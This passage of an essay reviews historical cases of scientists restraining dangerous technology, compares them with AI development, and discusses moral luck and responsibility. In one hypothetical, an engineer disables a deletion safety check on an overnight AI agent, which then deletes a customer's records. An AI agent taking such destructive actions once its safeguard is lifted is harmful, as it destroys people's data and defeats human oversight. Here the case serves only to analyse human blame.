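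Szilard helped start the American bomb project. He wrote the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that encouraged the United States to build an atomic bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). The committee set up in response did very little at first, so it is hard to say how much the letter sped up the project.

### Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos

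Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, because he believed the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. He left in December 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up on building theirs. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

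Rotblat's departure almost certainly made no difference to the bomb. The project employed more than 100,000 people, and it tested its first weapon seven months later. He might have had more influence on colleagues who had joined for the same reason, but they did not hear why he left. In an interview held by Digital Commonwealth, he said American authorities nearly stopped him from going and told him not to discuss his reasons. He first published a full explanation 40 years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985).

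Joseph Rotblat had far more influence after he left the Manhattan Project. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately to discuss nuclear weapons. Historians give these meetings some credit for preparing the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. How much Pugwash contributed is uncertain, and how much Rotblat himself contributed is even less certain. Governments had other reasons to negotiate, including the Cuban missile crisis and public alarm about radioactive fallout, and other unofficial meetings between Americans and Soviets began in the same period. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, but the award doesn't show what would have happened without them.

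If Rotblat had stayed at Los Alamos until the war ended, he could still have campaigned afterwards, as many of his colleagues did. But leaving may have given him more authority, and it allowed him to spend the next decades on other work.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Some worried that a laboratory might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment until they understood the dangers better. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

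The signatories had no power to enforce this, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, such as using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded. It began relaxing them within a few years, as evidence suggested that the dangers were smaller than people had feared.

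Without the letter, several laboratories would almost certainly have done the experiments sooner. Judging by what biologists learned later, those experiments would probably have caused no disaster, so the pause may not have prevented any harm. But it did change how the work continued. Scientists had graded precautions in place before the biotechnology industry existed, and politicians who wanted stricter laws found it easier to leave matters to the funding agency. Congress considered several bills in the following years and passed none.

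A small group could manage this because conditions were unusually favourable. Senior biologists ran their own laboratories and could decide not to do an experiment, and most depended on a few public funders. The pause was also short and covered only some experiments, so nobody had to give up a career or a business.

The organisers kept biological weapons off the conference agenda. Soviet biologists attended while their own government was secretly planning to use the new techniques to develop such weapons.

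### Soviet biological weapons after the ban

In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, after the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and others argued that they were of little use to the United States and would be cheap for its enemies to copy. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and banned states from developing or stockpiling such weapons. But it gave nobody the power to carry out inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing.

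Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading figure in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, seems to have had a large part in the Soviet biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s he urged the country's leaders to use molecular biology to make better weapons. They set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian and at its height employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the extent of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

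The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons long before Ovchinnikov, and would probably have continued without him. He may mostly have affected when the army took up genetic engineering and how much money biologists got for it. Pasechnik's defection probably exposed the programme a few years sooner than would otherwise have happened, since the Soviet Union collapsed soon afterwards and other insiders then talked.

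The convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union, the state that most needed restraining, which could cheat easily because nobody was checking. Distrust made the problem worse. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat, recalled assuming that the Americans were cheating too. But the United States had stopped, and most other countries never built such weapons on a large scale, so the people who had argued for restraint achieved something.

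### When restraint lasts

These cases are famous. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* set out to find more, looking for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on them. The group has investigated three. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from them, but warns that some of the lessons are speculative.

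One case is geoengineering, which here means putting particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Korzekwa estimates that its benefits could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and that it would cost about a thousandth as much, but climate scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments. Another case is nuclear power, which Italy banned and the United States made much more expensive through safety rules. A third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier, but nobody ran one for covid until companies had already tested several vaccines in the usual way.

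In these cases, restraint lasted longest when most people considered breaking the rules disgraceful and regulators could enforce them. It also helped that officials had good reason to refuse permission, because they would be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for a success. Restraint on use also slowed development. When utilities built fewer reactors, they had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and the high cost made new reactors easier to reject.

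Scientists seem to have the most influence early on, while a field is small. Research on geoengineering was close to taboo until 2006, when the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it. Two years later, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold. This is a fairly striking example of one person's influence, though Crutzen's paper ended restraint instead of starting it. Restraint is not always good. Korzekwa thinks current nuclear safety policy is gravely mistaken, and by his account some countries' reluctance to build reactors has caused thousands of deaths a year.

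His main doubt is whether the temptations were as strong as they look. Society as a whole might have gained trillions of dollars from faster vaccines, but Pfizer would have gained much less, so the company didn't have much of a temptation to resist.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law, has listed about 160 candidate cases of technologies being delayed, restrained or abandoned, though many still needed analysis when he gave that figure in a comment on his project. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), his summary, includes nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. He found only a few cases in which states held back for moral reasons or because of a treaty. Cost, bureaucratic infighting and political instability were common reasons. He thinks restraint was easier when a technology would take a long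 time to build, offered no profitable products along the way and belonged to a single institution, or when the public disliked it.

Some of his examples may not be cases of restraint. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers' preference for petrol cars, which they saw as more masculine and better suited to touring. But the batteries of the time also gave electric cars a short range, and dropping a product because it works badly isn't restraint.

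### Forgotten failures and unseen alternatives

Historians write about Szilard and the Asilomar conference partly because they had an effect. Many other scientists must have written worried letters or left projects without anyone noticing, so the well-known cases make individuals look more powerful than they usually are. Even Szilard's record is less impressive when his failures are included. In July 1945, he and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but it never reached Truman.

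Maas points to an opposite bias. People remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they planned but abandoned, so restraint may be more common than it seems. Both biases can operate at once, because one affects which people we remember and the other affects which technologies we remember. The studies of deaths largely avoid both, because the economists counted every death that met their criteria, even when nothing changed afterward.

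They still face the other difficulty, which is that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Azoulay and colleagues could estimate this by comparing many fields, but only as an average. For a single case, a historian has to guess how soon someone else would have done the same thing. For instance, reasonable people could disagree about whether the delay would have been a few weeks or a year if Joliot-Curie had agreed to secrecy.

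### How AI compares

AI shares two features with the cases in which restraint worked. Only a few companies can train frontier models, and they need specialised chips and large data centres, which are hard to hide. Korzekwa expects the history of nuclear power to be a better guide if powerful AI still needs large facilities and equipment that others can track. But a reactor under construction is obvious fairly early, whereas a data centre training an AI model can look much like one updating a search engine. Having few producers isn't enough to ensure restraint either. In spring 1939 only two groups were doing the crucial experiment on fission, and one refusal ended the agreement.

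Restraint is harder in AI than it was in some other fields because the commercial pressure is stronger. The biologists who paused in 1974 had no products to sell, and the first companies founded on their techniques were still about to appear. AI companies can sell each model while they develop the next, whereas Maas associates restraint with technologies that take a long time to develop and are unprofitable along the way. When one AI company holds back, its rivals gain customers, so the competition that Dafoe describes affects AI far more directly than it affected recombinant DNA.

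Berg could stop an experiment in his own laboratory, but most AI engineers work on projects their employers control. A taboo like the one on geoengineering is easiest to maintain when a field is small and few people have built careers in it, which has not been true of AI for a long time.

Partial restraint may also reduce risk less with AI than with nuclear power. Two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a country that prevents most of them prevents most of the risk. If a single very powerful AI system could endanger everyone, and nine out of ten developers refused to build it, their refusal might only determine which company does.

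## Can someone be responsible for an outcome they could not control?

A company that expects its rivals to build a dangerous AI system anyway may conclude that it is not responsible for the damage such a system does. This conclusion rests on the control principle, which most people accept when they first hear it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* defines it as the principle that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors they control. Control here comes in degrees and does not require the ability to secure an outcome. The principle explains why we excuse a nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle. Immanuel Kant took the idea very far. He thought a good will would still "sparkle like a jewel" even if it had no power to achieve anything.

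### Moral luck

Everyday moral judgement often conflicts with the control principle. In Bernard Williams's best-known example, from his 1976 paper *Moral Luck*, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, a sorrow at having been the one who did it, which a bystander would not feel.

Thomas Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979), a reply to Williams's paper of the same title, supposes that the driver had put off having his brakes checked and that the bad brakes contributed to the child's death. The driver would then blame himself for the death. If no child had run into the road, he would have blamed himself only slightly, for neglecting the brakes. He was equally negligent in both cases and had no control over whether a child ran into the road. Philosophers speak of moral luck when people judge someone differently because of factors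 outside that person's control.

Williams also imagined a painter, modelled on Gauguin, who abandons his family for his art without knowing whether he will succeed. Williams thought the painter's deepest feelings about the choice would depend on how his talent developed. Nagel replied that those feelings might not be moral ones. He argued that success could justify the painter morally only if it was true before he left that becoming a great painter would justify him and that failing would make his choice unforgivable. Founders of an AI company who expect its benefits to justify its risks are making a similar bet. By Nagel's reasoning, they should accept in advance that a bad result would condemn them.

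### Two careless releases

Suppose that two companies each train a model that is good at finding weaknesses in the software that runs water supplies. To meet a launch date, each team skips the same week of testing. Each release then has a 2% chance of leading to an attack that kills 50 people, so the teams impose the same risk:

0.02 × 50 = 1 expected death

Criminals use the second team's model to poison a town's water, and 50 people die. Nobody misuses the first team's model.

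On one view the teams are equally blameworthy, because they made the same choice with the same information and differed only in what happened afterwards. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who defends this view, accepts that the second team is to blame for more things, the deaths as well as the skipped tests, but denies that it is more blameworthy.

People who agree with him have to explain why almost everyone would be angrier with the second team. One common explanation, included in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that we know too little about lucky people to blame them as harshly. After a disaster, investigators read the emails and discover the skipped tests, whereas nobody investigates a release that went well. This is probably true of most real releases, but it doesn't explain the invented case, where we know the teams were equally careless and may still be angrier with one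 of them.

On the other view, the result itself adds blame. Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* argues that luck often affects how much blame people deserve, using the example of two equally reckless drivers, only one of whom kills a pedestrian. Nagel doesn't settle on either view, but he points out that people can state the harsher verdict beforehand, so it isn't just a reaction to the disaster. A parent who has left a baby in a filling bath knows, while running upstairs, that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it is alive.

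Nagel also suggests that in cases of negligence, culpability seems to be the product of the fault and the seriousness of the outcome. Taken literally, this would leave the first team with no blame at all, because its release did no harm. A slightly different formula fits his examples better:

blame = fault × (1 + harm)

We have no units for measuring fault, so this formula is only a sketch. It implies that a careless team deserves some blame whatever happens and more if people die, while Williams's lorry driver, whose fault is zero, deserves none.

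People who want to keep luck out of blame also have trouble knowing where to stop. Suppose a third team was just as careless and eager to launch, but could not train a model because of a chip shortage. If we ignore everything the teams did not control, the third team is as much to blame as the other two, even though it has released nothing. Nor did anyone on the three teams choose the genes and upbringing that partly shaped their character. Nagel thinks that if we keep subtracting luck this way, almost nothing will be left to judge, and he says he has no solution.

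The equal-blame view still seems better for the first two teams. It is reasonable to judge them only by their decisions to release, because we can ask people to decide differently but not to be luckier. The view is also the better guide for regulators, who would do better to penalise the skipped tests than the disasters. If a government fined only the teams whose releases led to disasters, it would fine one careless team in 50. It would have to charge that team $50 million to deter carelessness as much as a guaranteed fine of $1 million for every careless team would, and after a large enough disaster no company could pay the fine needed for deterrence.

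### Outcomes that would have happened anyway

Either team could have made an attack with its own model less likely by testing it properly. It is harder to hold someone responsible for an outcome that would have happened whatever they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes the traditional view that people are responsible for an act only if they could have done something else. We don't blame a boy for stealing someone's lunch if a bully forced him to do it or a disorder compelled him.

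In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued that this principle is false. *The Inevitable* (Fischer and Ravizza, 1992) gives a version of his argument in which Sam decides, for his own bad reasons, to murder the mayor. His friend Jack also wants the mayor dead and worries that Sam will lose his nerve, so he has secretly put a device in Sam's brain. If Sam shows any sign of wavering, Jack will use it to make him decide to shoot the mayor and then do it. Sam never wavers, so the device only monitors him, and he kills the mayor exactly as he would have without it.

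Sam could not have avoided killing the mayor, yet he is plainly to blame for it. Jack's device removed Sam's alternatives but played no part in what he did, whereas a bully's threat or a compulsion is the reason the boy steals. Defenders of the old principle reply that Sam could at least have begun to waver. That is a very small alternative, and it's hard to see why his responsibility should depend on it.

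Being responsible for an act does not necessarily make someone responsible for its consequences, as another case from Fischer and Ravizza shows. Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan cannot stop it, but she uses a weapon to deflect it to a less crowded part of the city. Joan is responsible for the missile hitting one district rather than another, but not for the fact that it hits Washington. Sam is responsible for an outcome that he could not have prevented either, so Joan's inability to prevent the strike can't be what excuses her.

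Their account has two stages. First, the way the person came to act must respond to reasons. This means that in at least one possible situation, deliberating in the same way, she would have had a reason to act differently and would have acted on it. Second, the outcome must depend on what she did. It does if it would not have happened had she acted differently, given the other events that actually led to it and without any backup that was never triggered. A person who passes both stages can be responsible for the outcome. Sam passes both. Without his shot, and with Jack's device still idle, the mayor would have lived. Joan fails the second stage because Elizabeth's missile was already in the air.

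Suppose a company runs an AI agent overnight on a customer's records, with a safety check that halts the agent if it tries to delete anything. The check keeps interrupting the work, and at six o'clock an engineer disables it so the job will finish on time. Her manager had already decided to disable it at seven if she hadn't. During the night the agent deletes the records.

The engineer weighed the deadline against the risk, and would have left the check on if, for example, she had known that the customer had no copies. If she had left it on and the manager had not intervened, the check would have stopped the agent. She therefore passes both stages and is responsible for the loss. The manager did not cause the loss unless he pressed her to hurry, but he can deserve blame for what he was prepared to do. If a bug had stopped the check from working a month earlier, the engineer would still deserve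 blame for trying to disable it. But the records would have been lost whatever she did, so, like Joan, she would not be responsible for the loss.

Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility excludes people who bring about an outcome solely because they believe they cannot prevent it, which matters for people who believe that AI is inevitable. An engineer might claim this exclusion by saying that she disabled the check only because someone else was going to. But the belief that something will happen anyway is rarely anyone's only reason for doing it, since it is equally a reason not to bother. She probably had other reasons too, such as wanting to go home on time or avoid an argument.

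Applying Fischer and Ravizza's account requires deciding what counts as the same way of deliberating and the same kind of process leading to the outcome, and they admit that they have no general rule for either. In *Moral Responsibility and Jointly Determined Consequences*, Brown rejects their argument that responsibility for an outcome depends on the outcome's sensitivity to what the person did.

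### Van Inwagen's defence of alternatives

Peter van Inwagen (2025) argues in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* that nobody is to blame for anything unless they were at some point able to act otherwise. Suppose Henry promised to feed a cat and the cat starved. If that is his fault, there must be something he should have done and did not do. If he had asked which of two things he ought to do, "Feed the cat" would have been the right answer only if he was able to feed it. So if he was never able to do anything else, there was nothing else he should have done, and the death was not his fault.

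This argument doesn't excuse the engineer, because she could have left the check on. Jack was ready to take over Sam's brain, but her manager was only ready to reach for the switch. But van Inwagen also has a principle about outcomes: people are responsible for a fact only if they could once have acted so that it would not have been a fact. Fischer (1998) quotes this principle in *Moral Responsibility and the Metaphysics of Free Will* in order to reject it. In van Inwagen's example, a man has to take a serum up-river to a village with plague. He gets drunk and misses the only boat, which hits a rock and sinks soon after leaving. Hundreds of villagers die, but under the principle he is not responsible for their deaths, however badly he behaved.

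Fischer agrees about the boat but thinks his own account explains it, since the boat did sink and the man would have been on it. He answers the general principle with a case in which two strangers shoot the mayor at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither killer could have prevented the death. If that excused one of them, it would excuse the other too, and nobody would be responsible for the fact that the mayor is dead. Van Inwagen can reply that each man is still responsible for shooting the mayor, but it is strange to say that neither is responsible for the fact that he is dead.

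Fischer also explains well why the principle is tempting. He distinguishes the fact that something happened from the fact that it was going to happen one way or another. The engineer is responsible for the loss of the records, but not for the fact that her company would have lost them even if she had left the check alone. Her manager and whoever set the deadline have more to do with that.

In practice the two theories will usually agree about someone in her position. She might have been able to copy the records, warn the customer or go over her manager's head. If any of these would have saved the records, she could have prevented the loss, and van Inwagen's principle doesn't excuse her. The theories differ only if she had no such option, and then only about whether she is responsible for the loss. Under both, she deserves blame for disabling the check.

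### Conviction, consequences and power

Max Weber, the German sociologist, was more interested in how people should decide what to do than in how to judge them afterwards. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he contrasted two ethics. Someone with an ethic of conviction does what is right in itself and blames bad results on God, the world or other people's stupidity. Someone with an ethic of responsibility has to answer for the foreseeable results of what he does. He has to expect other people to have ordinary human failings, so he cannot blame the results on those failings.

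An engineer acts from conviction if she refuses to build frontier models because she thinks it is wrong, whether or not her refusal changes anything. If she instead takes the job because she expects to make the models safer, she is appealing to consequences, and by Weber's standard she then has to count all the consequences she can foresee. If a rival is likely to hurry because her company is doing well, she has to count that too, even if the rival ought to behave better.

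An ethic of responsibility is easy to abuse, because people can justify almost anything with a hopeful forecast, and the forecaster's salary often depends on it. Weber knew that neither this ethic nor the ethic of conviction could determine when a good end justifies dangerous means. He was moved by the mature person who feels responsible for the consequences and still, at some point, refuses to go further. He thought that someone with a calling for politics needed both ethics.

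Weber's politician answers for what he could foresee, but that standard gives little guidance on a technology whose effects nobody can foresee. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, addressed this problem in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that older ethics dealt mainly with people close to one another in time and place, because few actions reached further. Modern technology can change the conditions of life for everyone, including people not yet born. Jonas thought responsibility grows with power. Parents have a duty to a newborn because its survival depends on them, and people who can endanger later generations have a duty to those generations for a similar reason.

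The power of technology grows faster than anyone's knowledge of its effects. Jonas thought that this gap adds to our duties instead of excusing us. In his view, we have to try to learn about distant effects and, where the survival of humanity may be at stake, give a bad forecast more weight than a good one. Nobody can have a duty to foresee the unforeseeable, but an AI developer can look for dangers it has no particular reason to expect, release a model in stages and keep the ability to withdraw it.

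Jonas's rule of giving priority to bad forecasts works less well when every option comes with a terrible one, as in the dispute over whether Anthropic makes AI safer or more dangerous. People who follow the rule still have to decide which forecast to fear more. If duty grows with power, a company's chief executive usually has far more of both than a junior tester. But a tester who is the only person to know about a fault temporarily has a power, and so a duty, that the chief executive lacks.

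People can accept responsibility in principle without exercising it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* separates what Jonas called the sense of responsibility, thinking ahead about what one's actions may do to others, from the duty to pay for damage and from liability to punishment. In one study it describes, people who put more trust in a self-driving car were less likely to stay alert enough to take over. Respondents generally said they accepted responsibility when using such a car, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take back control. People who supervise AI systems at work may behave differently from the drivers in these studies, but it would be unwise to assume they do.

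### Answering without fault

A developer may do everything Jonas could ask and still release a model that kills someone. Many philosophers worry that nobody would then be responsible, because nobody had enough control or foresight. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* argues that the difficulty is that a great many people would be responsible, in the sense of being answerable for the death. On his account, answerability can be strict, meaning that it requires no fault. People are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a prior obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

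Williams's lorry driver meets both conditions. He killed the child, and every driver has an obligation to guard against collisions. If the parents ask him what happened, he owes them an account of what he did and an assurance that he took care. He cannot decently tell them that it was bad luck and has nothing to do with him. His answer may be very short, perhaps only that he did his best and failed for reasons beyond his control.

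Kiener bases this on an idea of the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason still applies after someone fails to do what it required. A father who doesn't take his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, when the driver's precautions fail, his obligation to protect pedestrians still requires him to do the next best thing, which includes answering the parents. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but accepts that it is not a proof.

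In one of Kiener's AI cases, Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and neither person was at fault. Kiener thinks both must answer to the victims if asked. How much each contributed may affect how strong the obligation is, or whom the victims should ask first, but not whether it exists.

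One objection is that strict answerability unfairly burdens people for their bad luck. Kiener can reply that the burden is fairly light. Under strict liability, the law can make people pay or punish them however careful they were, but someone who is strictly answerable can avoid blame by showing that she took care. Answering can still be hard, though. An engineer may have to face a grieving family, reporters and lawyers, and an honest apology may become evidence in court. It would be fairer if her company did much of the answering, since it chose the product and has more power to change it.

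The other objection is that strict answerability makes the word "responsible" meaningless. The philosopher David Shoemaker thinks that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. The lorry driver did not decide to hit anyone and has no reason to drive differently in future, so on Shoemaker's view he has nothing to justify. He might be giving the parents something closer to sympathy than to an answer. In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), Kiener also responds to the charge that "strict answerability" is a contradiction in terms.

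The second objection has some force against the way Kiener applies his idea to AI. He assumes that everyone involved in developing and using an AI system shares a general obligation to guard against its usual risks. If so, an accident could make hundreds of people answerable, and he admits that it would be impractical to question them all and unjust to single out a few. The idea is more useful when applied to people with specific jobs, such as the person who signed off on the tests.

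A duty to answer for an accident, even without fault, is also hard to do without. After an accident, nobody yet knows whether anyone was at fault, and the people who made the system usually have most of the evidence. If they had to answer only once somebody had proved them at fault, they would often never have to answer. Victims need a right to ask an engineer for an answer before they can know that she was faultless, whether or not her answer counts as moral responsibility in the full sense.

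### Which kinds of responsibility survive

A person can easily be causally responsible for an outcome they could not control. They can also be blameworthy for their choice, provided that they could respond to reasons and knew enough about the risk. It is much less certain that the result adds to their blame. On the equal-blame view, a bad result never makes anyone more blameworthy than their choice already did. According to van Inwagen, people are not to blame at all for a result they could never have prevented.

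People also remain answerable without control over the outcome, and if Kiener is right, they can remain answerable even when their choice was faultless. Forward-looking responsibility is easier to lose, because it ends when a person's influence does. An engineer who can no longer help make a system safe may still have to explain what she did to it.

The company that expects its rivals to build a dangerous system anyway may therefore not be responsible for the fact that somebody was going to build one. But if it builds the system itself and tests it badly, it is to blame for that and has to answer to the people the system harms.

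## Does acting as if one has a choice preserve responsibility?

Engineers at an AI company may feel that they have no real choice about what they work on, because the company will release its next model whatever they say, and a rival will release a similar one if it doesn't. People often tell them that they can stay responsible by acting as if they had a choice. This advice could rest on any of three ideas: that responsibility consists in treating one's choice as open, that nobody can make a decision without treating it as open, or that people who treat their choices as open behave differently and so change what happens. Philosophers can assess the first two ideas by argument, but testing the third takes experiments, and psychologists have run many of them.

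### Responsibility as an attitude

Responsibility can't consist in an attitude, because people could then lose or acquire it too easily. An engineer who convinced herself that she was only a cog would not be responsible for anything she did while she believed it. Disaster survivors who blamed themselves for deaths they could not have prevented would be responsible for those deaths, yet their friends are right to tell them that they are not.

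The attitude might still be one condition of responsibility among several. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza require a responsible person to have come to see herself as someone whose choices affect the world and whom others can fairly praise or blame for them. Children usually learn this when their parents hold them to account for hitting a brother or breaking a plate. Anyone who never learned it would not be responsible under this condition, but few adults could claim that exemption. An engineer who accepts a bonus for her own good work and resents her manager's bad decisions evidently thinks that people, including herself, are responsible for their choices.

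### Kant's idea of freedom

In the last part of his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant gave the best-known argument that people have to regard their choices as free. He had already argued that a free will would be subject to the moral law. To show that the law binds us, he needed to show that we are free, but he thought nobody could prove this by studying the world, because every event in it has an earlier cause.

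Kant's way around the problem starts with thinking. Someone who reasons her way to a conclusion has to regard it as her own work. If she came to believe that a drug had put it into her head, she would stop treating it as something she had reasons for. Similarly, a person who decides for reasons has to think that those reasons move her, rather than an outside force that would have moved her regardless. Kant calls this acting under the idea of freedom, and he thinks a rational being cannot act in any other way. He concludes that such a being is really free "in a practical respect", meaning that every law that would bind a free being also binds this one.

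Kant explains in a footnote that he argues this way to avoid having to prove freedom as a theoretical matter. He doesn't claim in the last step that regarding oneself as free makes one free. Suppose that a free engineer who found a dangerous fault would have a duty to report it. Another engineer, who may or may not be free in the theoretical sense, has found the same fault and is wondering what to do. She has the same facts and has to settle the same question. If a physicist told her that the state of the universe a billion years ago had already fixed her answer, she would still not know what it was and would still have to decide.

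Kant worried that he had argued in a circle, using freedom to establish the moral law and the moral law to establish freedom. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he started from duty instead. He imagined a prince who threatens to execute a man unless the man gives false evidence against someone honest. The man might not dare to say whether he would refuse, but he would admit that he could, because he knows that he ought to.

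The comparison to thinking also has a problem. An accountant who knows that her brain is a physical organ doesn't start to doubt her sums, because she thinks it usually gets sums right. So a person may only need to believe that reasons guide her decisions, not that her decisions have no earlier causes. That weaker belief is enough for an AI engineer, who can treat competition from rivals as a consideration, perhaps a weighty one, without thinking that it forces her to sign the release form.

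Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns only the will, not its effects, so it gives her no reason to think that her refusal would delay the model at all.

### Deliberating about a locked door

In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), van Inwagen made the stronger claim that nobody can deliberate about whether to do something without believing that they are able to do it and also able not to. He gave the example of someone in a room with two doors who believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but doesn't know which. That person can decide which handle to try first, but cannot deliberate about which door to leave by. Van Inwagen concluded that people who deny free will contradict themselves whenever they deliberate, but not that they are wrong to deny it, since a belief that nobody can avoid might still be false.

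Dana Nelkin, an American philosopher, thinks instead that a person who is deliberating has to believe that her deliberation will explain which option she takes. The person in the room can't believe this, because the lock will explain which door she leaves by. A determinist can believe it about most of her decisions, because her deliberation can cause what she does even if it has causes of its own.

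Derk Pereboom, who doubts that anyone has the free will needed to deserve blame, gives two conditions for deliberating rationally. The person must not already be certain what she will do, and as far as she can tell, each option must be consistent with everything she treats as settled. She must also believe that if she judged one option best, she would normally take it as a result. The second condition explains the room example, because judging the left-hand door best won't get anyone through it if it's locked.

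Nelkin and Pereboom have the stronger position. They can explain why nobody deliberates about whether to leave through a door they know is locked, without having to say that every determinist who makes a decision contradicts himself. Their accounts also mean that an engineer deciding whether to sign a release form doesn't have to pretend anything. She can deliberate as long as she hasn't made up her mind and will do what she judges best. But if she is certain that the company will release the model whatever she does, she can't deliberate about whether it will be released, though she may be wrong to be certain.

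Pereboom's conditions count against a common way of giving up. An engineer who says "I know I'll sign, I always do" is using a prediction about herself to settle a question she is supposed to settle by deciding. A colleague who knows her well could correctly make the same prediction, but only the engineer has to decide whether to sign.

The argument about deliberation supports forward-looking responsibility more strongly than it supports blame. Pereboom thinks people can have a duty to prevent harm and to change their behavior for the better even if nobody ever deserves to suffer for what they did. A person can take on such a duty only while she still has something to decide.

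### Resolving to do what most people fail to do

Most people who try to stop smoking start again within a year. A smoker who knows this and decides to stop seems to face a dilemma. If she believes she will probably fail, her decision is hardly serious, but if she believes she will succeed, she is ignoring the evidence. Berislav Marušić argues in *Evidence and Agency* (2015) that she can reasonably believe she will succeed. Whether she smokes is up to her, so she should settle the question by considering her reasons for stopping rather than the success rate. Her insurance company, which does not decide whether she smokes, should use the statistics. Jean-Paul Sartre would have accused her of bad faith if she treated her own future conduct as something that would merely happen to her.

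Suppose an engineer resolves to raise a safety problem at every review until the company fixes it. Say that one in five people who make such a resolution keep it, and that companies fix one in ten of the problems that somebody keeps raising. An outsider would put the chance that her resolution leads to a fix at

0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

or 2%. If Marušić is right, she should not count the one in five against herself, because keeping the resolution is up to her. When she decides whether it's worth the trouble, she should think of the chance as 10%. But she has to accept the one in ten, which depends on her managers, and no amount of resolve entitles her to believe that they will listen.

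This can go badly when failure harms other people. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*, describe Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a book but would never get around to writing the review if he accepted. They think he should decline. If he follows Marušić, he accepts, sincerely resolves to write it, and probably lets everybody down. An engineer who takes sole charge of monitoring a dangerous system should consider her record as well as her resolve, and ask someone to check on her. She can do that without expecting to fail, just as the smoker can throw away her cigarettes.

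### James, Vaihinger and Havel

William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, wrote in his diary in 1870 that his first act of free will would be to believe in free will. In *The Will to Believe* (1896) he argued that people are sometimes justified in believing something the evidence can't settle, when they have to choose and the choice matters. He also thought a belief can help make itself true. He wrote that a few robbers can loot a whole train because they can count on one another, while each passenger expects to be shot if he resists alone. If the passengers all believed the others would join them, they would resist, and nobody would try to rob trains.

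In James's example, the passengers must each believe that the others will rise too. A passenger who alone acts on that belief gets shot. Companies have a similar problem when each would slow down if the others did, and one company's good attitude doesn't solve it.

In *The Philosophy of "As If"* (1911), the German philosopher Hans Vaihinger recommended using ideas known to be false when they are useful, such as treating a circle as a polygon with infinitely many sides. He thought free will was another useful fiction, which judges need so that they can pass sentence. A mathematician's fiction leads to the right answer and harms nobody, but a prisoner has good reason to complain if the judge who jailed him thought the prisoner's free will was only a convenient fiction. Vaihinger's version of "as if" therefore gives blame very little support.

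The Czech playwright Václav Havel asked a more practical question about how to live under a communist government that nobody in the country could remove. In *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), he describes a greengrocer who puts a sign saying "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. The greengrocer doesn't care about the slogan. He displays it because everyone does, and because there could be trouble if he didn't. One day he stops displaying it, stops voting in elections he knows are a farce, and begins to say what he thinks at meetings. He loses his job as shop manager and goes to work in a warehouse for less pay, and his children may lose their chance of higher education.

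Havel calls this living within the truth. Adam Michnik and others in the Polish opposition had the similar idea of living as if they were already free. Havel and the other signatories of Charter 77, a human rights declaration, kept asking the Czechoslovak government to obey laws it had passed but did not intend to follow.

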